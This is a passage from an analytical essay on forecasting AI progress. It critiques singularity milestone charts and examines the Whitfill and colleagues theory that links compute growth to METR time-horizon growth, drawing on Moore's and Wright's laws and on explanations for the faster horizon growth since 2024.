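The axes also favour a straight line. Suppose an event happened t years ago and the next one on the list happened r · t years ago, where r is a fraction. The interval between them is

Δ = t · (1 − r)

and so

log Δ = log t + log(1 − r)

The interval can't be longer than t, because the next event has already happened, so every point lies on or below the diagonal where the two axes are equal. If the next event is between a tenth and nine tenths as old as the current one, the second term is between −1 and −0.05. The points then lie within about one OOM below the diagonal, while the horizontal axis covers about ten, so a line with a slope near 1 will fit them well.

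A point can be far below the diagonal only if the list has two events very close together in the distant past. This is almost impossible because most of the ancient dates in Modis's tables are given to two significant figures, so two events from about four billion years ago either have the same date or are listed at least 100 million years apart.

Three of the lists end with an entry for the present, dated zero years ago, which puts the event before it exactly on the diagonal. The University of Arizona list goes straight from early humans, two million years ago, to "Us", leaving out fire, farming and writing. It still produces a point on the trend, because the interval and the age are both two million years.

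A straight diagonal is not guaranteed. If the events were spaced every 100 million years, the points would form a flat line until the last one. The slope is near 1 only if the events become steadily sparser further back in time. That would happen if change had really accelerated, but also if people know more about the recent past and care more about it. Kurzweil's chart can't distinguish between these explanations.

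The slope also fixes the date of the supposed singularity. If each interval is a constant fraction of the event's age, t, then the number of events per year is proportional to 1/t and goes to infinity as t approaches zero, which on this chart is the year it was drawn.

Before Kurzweil's book came out, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked in *Postscript Re* (Lanier, 2000) whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit his curves. As a parallel, he listed moral advances in America, which had seemed to him as a child to be heading for a singularity in about 1969. The table plots part of his list in Kurzweil's way, counting back from 1969. It dates the civil rights struggle from the Montgomery bus boycott and the anti-war movement from the marches of 1965.

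| Event | Years before 1969 | Years to next event |
|---|---|---|
| American independence, 1776 | 193 | 85 |
| Civil War, 1861 | 108 | 59 |
| Women's suffrage, 1920 | 49 | 35 |
| Civil rights struggle, 1955 | 14 | 10 |
| Anti-war movement, 1965 | 4 | – |

On logarithmic axes, the four points have a slope of 0.82 and an R² of 0.99, but no moral singularity followed. Lanier added that a pessimist could show space exploration declining by picking events from Sputnik and Apollo to the failed Mars missions of the late 1990s.

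### Opposite forecasts from the same milestones

Modis accepts that milestones have been arriving faster, but he expects the pace to fall. He merged the events in his thirteen lists into 28 milestones and fitted two curves to them. One was an exponential, in which each interval is 0.47 times the one before. The other was based on a logistic curve, in which the pace peaks and then declines. He preferred the logistic, with a confidence level of 70% against 30% for the exponential, and put the peak at about 1990.

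These percentages only weakly support either forecast. Modis later wrote that the data were too uncertain to take the fits seriously. He prefers the logistic fit largely because he believes all natural growth is logistic. A reviewer of the 2002 paper pointed him to a separate list of 13 events by Richard Coren, and the logistic fit to that list peaked in about 1860. Modis called the agreement with his own fit exceptionally good, though also fortuitous. The 130-year gap between the two peaks is tiny on a scale of 15 billion years, but far too large for deciding whether change will speed up or slow down in the next few decades.

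In 2002, the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi challenged a different part of the evidence for acceleration, arguing that the common versions of Moore's Law did not match the historical record of computer chips. That dispute concerns measured quantities such as transistor counts, so better data could settle it more easily than a dispute over milestones.

The two milestone curves make different predictions. The exponential puts the next three milestones 13.4, 6.3 and 3.0 years apart. Each interval is about 0.47 times the one before, so infinitely many milestones would fit into 13.4 / (1 − 0.47), or about 25 years. Modis (2012) calculated that this pattern implied more milestones in 2025 than in the 20th century. The logistic puts the next milestone 38 years after the last one, which Modis dates to 1995.

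In an update twenty years after the original paper, also titled *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis judged that the exponential forecast had failed because he saw none of the milestones it predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018. The logistic forecast of a milestone around 2033 was still open, and he suggested that a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and other fields might fulfil it. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), Modis uses milestones from fire to artificial intelligence and again concludes that the rise may soon slow. Korotayev, who reanalysed the milestone charts, considers the past acceleration real and finds that very simple equations describe it surprisingly well. But he too interprets the singularity as a turning point after which the pace gradually falls.

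It is less clear than Modis suggests that the exponential failed. A defender could nominate as milestones the iPhone, launched in 2007, or the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Deciding whether these rank with the invention of writing takes the same kind of judgement that went into the original lists.

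## From matching slopes to a causal law

The curves that Kurzweil and Modis drew depend only on the date, so they can't predict what would happen if developers spent less on research. A causal law has to make that kind of prediction. Whitfill and colleagues have made the fullest attempt to derive such a law for AI. They argue that the growth rate of time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

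### How the theory links compute to horizon

The theory has two equations. In the first, the time horizon H depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by a factor A for better algorithms:

H = F(A · C)

If A rises from 1 to 2, a developer can get the same result with half the compute. F can be any smooth function. Writing g for a growth rate in OOM per year, the equation implies

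g_H = γ · (g_C + g_A)

where γ is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to effective compute.

The second equation describes where better algorithms come from. Whitfill and colleagues take it from the economist Charles Jones's theory of how research produces growth:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

E is the compute that developers spend on experiments, and λ and β are positive constants. More experiments speed up progress, while β allows for ideas becoming harder to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experiments grow quickly, this fraction rises and algorithms improve faster, until A^β is growing as fast as E^λ. From then on the growth rate is steady:

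g_A = (λ/β) · g_E

At recent rates of compute growth, half of any gap from this steady rate closes within months. If developers also divide their R&D compute, R, between training and experiments in constant proportions, C and E both grow as fast as R. Substituting gives the main result:

g_H = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g_R

From 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and compute grew at steady rates, so γ must have been constant, which requires F to be a power law. If F remains a power law, halving the growth rate of R&D compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

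The slopes are equal only if γ · (1 + λ/β) equals 1, which the theory does not require. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which makes the product 0.89. R&D compute growth of 3.5-fold (0.54 OOM) a year would then lengthen the horizon by 0.48 OOM a year, close to the 0.52 OOM a year implied by a seven-month doubling time. If λ/β were only 0.2, the horizon line would be about half as steep as the compute line, but halving compute growth would still halve horizon growth.

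The theory's two equations contain all of its causal claims. If these are right, the steady trends show that γ was constant, but the trends can't show that the equations are right.

### The assumptions behind proportionality

One assumption is that experimental compute, not the number of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues relax it in an appendix by giving research staff a weight of 0.67 and experimental compute a weight of 0.33. Given that OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, they calculate that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small because staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute, so they account for little of the growth even with a weight of 0.67.

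That reasoning fails if AI systems take over much of the research. The supply of research labour could then grow very quickly, and better algorithms could produce better AI researchers without any increase in compute. The extreme version of this feedback is called a software-only singularity, and the theory explicitly rules it out. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had begun improving faster for reasons other than faster scaling of training compute. If AI-assisted research turns out to be the cause, that finding would count against the theory's assumption.

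The theory also assumes that the shares of compute for training and experiments stay constant. If the shares change, the main formula holds only when the ratio of experimental to training compute equals λ/β. Whitfill and colleagues consider this ratio plausible, but with λ/β at 0.95 it would require developers to divide their compute almost equally, and elsewhere in the paper they assume that training takes only a tenth. If training compute grows by 0.5 OOM a year from that split and experimental compute by 0.7, total R&D compute grows by 0.68, and the main formula overestimates horizon growth by about 14%. This error is tolerable for a forecast of several years, but it would be larger if the shares shifted faster.

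### Comparing models within a family

To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in a family share nearly the same algorithms, so A is fixed. If the theory is right, plotting the horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both, although better algorithms could place one line above the other.

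They had 30 data points, many of them different benchmark results for the same model. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. For the Llama models, they measured the horizon on METR's own tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does. They fitted a single slope to all the data, with a separate height for each combination of family and benchmark, and got an R² of 0.906. This R² is based only on the variation left after allowing for the different heights, so it would reach 1 only if every line were straight and had the same slope.

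The lines level off somewhat for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, so the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, was trained on about 50 times as much text per parameter as the largest, with 405 billion. A larger model trained on less text could have reached the small model's loss, or average error in predicting text, with less compute. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least that would have achieved its loss. This moves the small models to the left on the chart, which straightens the line and raises R² to 0.949.

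The main weakness of comparing two time trends is that models released years apart differ in algorithms, data and money as well as compute. Comparing models within a family avoids this because they differ mainly in size. Compute in this comparison spans about four OOM, while models typically depart from the compute trend by a few tenths of an OOM. Board games allow even freer experiments. Fogelson and colleagues cite studies of Hex, Pentago and Connect Four in which playing strength rose as a power of training compute, which is the form F must have in the theory.

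Whitfill and colleagues don't consider their check decisive, because it covers only two families and some levelling off remains after the adjustment. They also point out that the result doesn't favour their theory over others in which γ is constant. A curve in which γ falls as compute rises fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, though some improvement is expected from its extra parameter.

A larger gap is that the check covers only the first equation. No one varied experimental compute to see whether algorithms improved faster. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress, measured as the horizon growth not due to training compute, is a factor of 3.5 a year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. That is roughly as fast as R&D compute has grown, so compute and algorithms each account for about half of the horizon's growth. If compute growth halved and algorithms kept improving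 at their old pace, horizon growth would fall by only a quarter. Whether it would fall by a quarter or a half depends entirely on the second equation, which the comparison within families doesn't test.

### Why the elasticities disagree

The published figures imply very different elasticities. The table compares the within-family estimate with the earlier ones and adds one from the step-error mechanism, in which halving the error rate per step doubles the horizon.

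| Method | Elasticity | Effect of ten times the compute on the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Step errors (Fogelson and colleagues) | 0.15 | 1.4 times |
| Within Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 (Whitfill and colleagues) | 0.45 | 2.8 times |
| Within three LLaMA families (Ho and colleagues) | 0.62 | 4.2 times |
| Time trends since 2019 | 0.80 | 6.3 times |
| Time trends since 2023 | 1.20 | 16 times |
| Time trends since 2024 | 1.77 | 59 times |

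The two within-family estimates are compatible, because the three families that Ho and colleagues used ranged from 0.44 to 0.74. The time trends give higher figures mostly because they include gains from improvements other than compute. If algorithms improve as fast as compute grows, the ratio of the slopes should be twice the within-family elasticity, or 0.91, which is not far from the ratio of 0.80 since 2019.

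The lowest figure comes from scaling laws, formulas for how loss falls as compute rises. Leaving out the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, loss is proportional to C^(−α). Fogelson and colleagues treat the error rate as proportional to this loss. Halving the error rate then takes 2^(1/α) times the compute, which they put at roughly 90 for the Chinchilla scaling law. Since halving the error rate doubles the horizon, the elasticity is

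log 2 / log 90 = 0.15

At 0.70 OOM per year, training compute takes 2.8 years to grow 90-fold, so the horizon would double every 2.8 years instead of every seven months. Better algorithms narrow this gap, but even if effective compute grows 11.4-fold a year, as Fogelson and colleagues estimate for the frontier, the horizon would double only every 22 months. Their mechanism can explain why the horizon grows exponentially, but the growth it predicts is about three times too slow.

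The weak point is probably the step from loss to errors. Loss averages over every word in a text, and most words have little to do with whether a program works. Models can also notice and correct their mistakes. Suppose a mistake ruins a task only if the model also misses it in two later checks, each as unreliable as the first attempt. The error rate is then proportional to the cube of the loss, so the elasticity triples to 0.46. The number of checks was chosen to fit, so the example only shows how large a correction the mechanism needs.

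The within-family estimates could also be too high. Formulas that convert benchmark scores into horizons are fitted to models released over several years, during which developers improved both general knowledge and the ability to carry out long tasks. A larger model from the same family may improve more in knowledge than in that ability, and the formula would then overestimate its horizon.

One comparison supports an elasticity of about 0.5. By Fogelson and colleagues' estimates, effective compute at the frontier grows by 1.06 OOM a year, while a horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 0.52 OOM a year. The ratio is 0.49, close to the within-family figure of 0.454. This agreement is better evidence than a match between two slopes, because the within-family figure doesn't come from dividing one time trend by another. But estimates of algorithmic progress are very uncertain. If algorithms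 improved twofold a year instead of 2.8-fold, the ratio would be 0.57.

### Moore's Law, Wright's law and the problem of telling them apart

Researchers who study the cost of technology have faced the same problem for decades. In its general form, Moore's Law makes the cost of a technology fall exponentially with time:

cost = B · 10^(−m · t)

Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, makes cost fall with experience, measured by cumulative production x:

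cost = K · x^(−w)

Under Moore's law, costs fall however much anyone produces, whereas under Wright's law producing more makes them fall faster, which gives governments a reason to subsidise young industries.

In 1979 D. Sahal pointed out that the two laws become indistinguishable if production grows exponentially. If x = x₀ · 10^(g · t), substituting for t in the first formula gives the second, with

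w = m / g

The same algebra earlier produced a power law between AI and a savings account. For AI, the date corresponds to time in Moore's Law, and compute corresponds to production. As long as compute grows at a steady rate, a horizon that depends on the date follows the same path as one that depends on compute.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, checked this with data on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They found that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and that the values of w they measured directly were close to those they calculated from m / g. They then tested the laws by fitting each one to the data up to an earlier date and forecasting the later costs, which they already knew. Wright's law produced the best forecasts, and Moore's law did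 almost as well. They dropped a version that combined time and experience. It fitted past data well but forecast badly, because they could not separate the two effects in the data.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the comparison for 51 products using yearly changes instead of levels, and found that the two laws tend to forecast about equally well. They also worked out why. If Wright's law is true, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, based on m yearly changes, is proportional to

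τ + (τ² / m) · r_f² / (r_p² + v)

where r_p and r_f are the average past and future growth rates of experience, and v is the variance of the past growth rates. The first term comes from future surprises and the second from not knowing the exponent exactly. With five years of data, a five-year forecast and perfectly steady growth, the sum is 5 + 5 = 10, the same as for Moore's Law. If past growth rates had varied with a standard deviation as large as their average, it would be 5 + 2.5 = 7.5. Wright's law can therefore forecast much better only if production has grown unevenly, and for most products it hasn't.

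Some evidence favours time over experience as the explanation for falling costs. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Magee and others on technologies whose costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by yearly patents, did not grow exponentially.

The choice between the laws hardly affects a forecast in which nothing unusual happens, but it matters to anyone who wants to change production. Nagy and colleagues give the example of a sudden increase in the growth of solar panel production. Wright's law predicts that costs would then fall faster, while Moore's law predicts that they would keep falling at the same rate.

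METR's chart also shows a trend without showing its cause. According to Fithian, Steinhardt has compared the chart with the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and suggested that it could play a similar role for the risks of AI. The Keeling Curve, too, shows only that carbon dioxide is rising. Scientists used other evidence, such as the isotopes in the carbon, to trace the rise to fossil fuels.

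### Cause running the other way

Even when production and cost fit a curve well, falling costs may be raising production rather than the reverse, since lower prices lead people to buy more. The economist William Nordhaus showed how large the resulting error can be. Suppose that costs fall by 5% a year regardless of production. Demand grows by 5% a year for unrelated reasons, and by another 1% for every 1% fall in price. Production then grows by about 10% a year while costs fall by 5%. A regression gives an exponent of −0.5, so each doubling of production seems to cut costs by 29%, even though production has no effect on costs.

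The same could happen with AI. Models that can complete longer tasks bring in more revenue and attract more investors, and developers spend the money on compute. Part of the relation between compute and time horizon since 2019 could therefore exist because better models led developers to buy more compute.

Solving both problems requires a large change in production that is unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) found one in American arms production during the Second World War, which they studied in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* Military needs set demand, and production rose sharply and then fell. Ford, for example, raised output of its M-20 armoured car to 400 a month by September 1943 and cut it sharply by the following spring. The labour needed per car kept falling throughout. Because output did not follow a steady exponential, the researchers could estimate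 the effects of experience and time separately.

Lafond and colleagues used 152 monthly series on labour productivity, the unit costs of more than 500 products, and price indices for military contracts. The time trend accounted for 33%, 60% and 54% of the fall in costs respectively. They concluded that experience and time mattered about equally, and the published version, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), kept that conclusion. However, products differed widely, and without data on research spending they could not determine why experience lowered costs. The even split is an average for wartime manufacturing, so it can't be applied to AI, but it shows that a series can depend on both an input and the date. Regressing costs on experience alone would have attributed the whole fall to experience.

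No one has yet studied a comparable shock to AI compute. GPT-5's drop in training compute doesn't qualify, because it came from a change in methods that also affected the model's horizon. A chip shortage or an export ban that cut some developers' compute would be closer to the wartime case, as long as it didn't also change their access to data, staff and new ideas.

### What a compute slowdown would do

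The choice between time and compute greatly affects forecasts. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030 and assumed that spending would then keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. They also assumed that computing power per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028, and then its growth slows. To project horizon growth, they multiplied the projected compute growth by the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth.

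Whitfill and colleagues' theory predicts the first model with a 50% horizon of one month in 2033. Extending the time trend gives 2029, regardless of how much compute growth slows. For a one-month horizon at 80% success, the delay is seven years. They call the scenario primarily illustrative and published a web tool that converts any other compute path into a horizon forecast.

A simplified case shows why the delays are so long. Suppose compute growth falls to a quarter of its old rate at the start of 2028, and the old trend would have reached a one-month horizon 15 months after that. The middle row assumes that compute accounts for half of past horizon growth and that algorithms keep improving independently of compute.

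| What drives the horizon | Growth after 2028, compared with before | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 100% | April 2029 |
| Half compute, half algorithms that improve regardless | 62.5% | January 2030 |
| Compute, directly and through experiments | 25% | January 2033 |

Most of the delay comes from the link between experiments and algorithms, which is the least tested part of the theory. In the bottom row, each further month of progress on the old trend takes four months, so longer horizons and higher success rates, which the old trend reaches later, are delayed more.

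If γ falls as compute grows, the delays would be longer. The curve that allows for this raises the delay for a one-week horizon from two years to seven. Delays would be shorter if models reached these milestones before compute slowed. For example, Moss's steady-growth fit to METR's newer data puts one-month tasks in September 2028, several months before the 2029 date that Whitfill and colleagues get from the older trend.

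### The faster growth since 2024

That earlier date reflects a problem for the theory, which starts from the observation that both series grow steadily. METR's horizon slope since 2024 is 1.24 OOM per year, while training compute at the frontier has grown by about 0.70. With γ at 0.454, algorithms would have to improve by

1.24 / 0.454 − 0.70 = 2.0 OOM

a year, or about 100-fold. The second equation would then require experimental compute to grow more than 100-fold a year as well. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI's spending on R&D compute less than doubled from 2024 to 2025. Even the slower horizon slope since 2023 would need algorithms to improve 14-fold a year. Either the relation between compute and horizon changed, or METR's figures overstate how much the horizon grew.

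The forum post *METR Time Horizons* favours reinforcement learning as the explanation, since developers could multiply the compute used for it many times while it was still a small part of the total. The post calculates that after two years, doubling every three and a half months would leave the horizon about ten times as long as doubling every seven months, equivalent to two extra years of progress. It says total compute did not grow any faster to produce these gains. If this is right, the horizon depends less on total compute than the earlier trends suggested.

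The gains should end once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute, because the compute spent on it could then grow only as fast as the total. The post therefore forecast a return to seven-month doublings by 2027. METR's November report of faster progress at Anthropic is evidence against an early slowdown, although it concerns benchmark scores at one company.

In the theory's terms, reinforcement learning was a jump in A that did not require a matching jump in E. If such jumps are rare, compute growth could still determine the pace over decades but be a poor predictor of it over any three or four years. The steady growth from 2019 to 2025 would then cover too short a period to estimate the relation.

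Increased inference compute, which a model uses while it works on a task, is a rival explanation for the growth in task length. Reasoning models use far more of it than earlier models, and Ord has argued that it accounts for much of the recent progress. If so, growth should slow when the cost per task becomes too high. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view. A comment on that post suggests comparing the doubling times of inference cost and time horizon. If both double every four months, the cost of replacing an hour of human work stays the same. If cost instead doubles every three months, it rises 16-fold in a year while the horizon grows 8-fold, so replacing an hour of work costs twice as much by the end of the year.

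Fogelson and colleagues cite Ord's finding that extra inference compute brings sharply diminishing returns on METR's tasks. Developers therefore probably could not have sustained the acceleration just by letting the same models work for longer. But the effects of training and inference are hard to separate, because reinforcement learning trains models to make good use of longer reasoning. METR could separate them by giving older and newer models the same inference budget per task. Any acceleration that remained would have to come from training or better tools.

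Measurement may also have exaggerated the change. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 80% horizons had stagnated after GPT-4, risen quickly up to o3, and then returned to roughly their earlier slope, while the 50% horizons, which had previously moved with them, showed no clear slowdown. One commenter added that some METR staff also suspected noise in the recent 50% estimates. The 80% horizon is more affected by failures on short tasks, while the 50% horizon is more affected by long tasks, for which METR has the fewest reliable human completion times. A gap between the two is therefore a reason to doubt the latest figures.

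But the known errors are too small to explain the acceleration. Each of METR's corrections would lower the slope by about 0.03 to 0.05 OOM per year, while the slope since 2024 is 0.68 higher than the slope since 2019. Reinforcement learning fits the timing best, since horizon growth sped up in October 2024, a month after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Testing this explanation would require developers to publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, separately from pre-training. Researchers could then see whether horizon growth slows when growth in that compute does.
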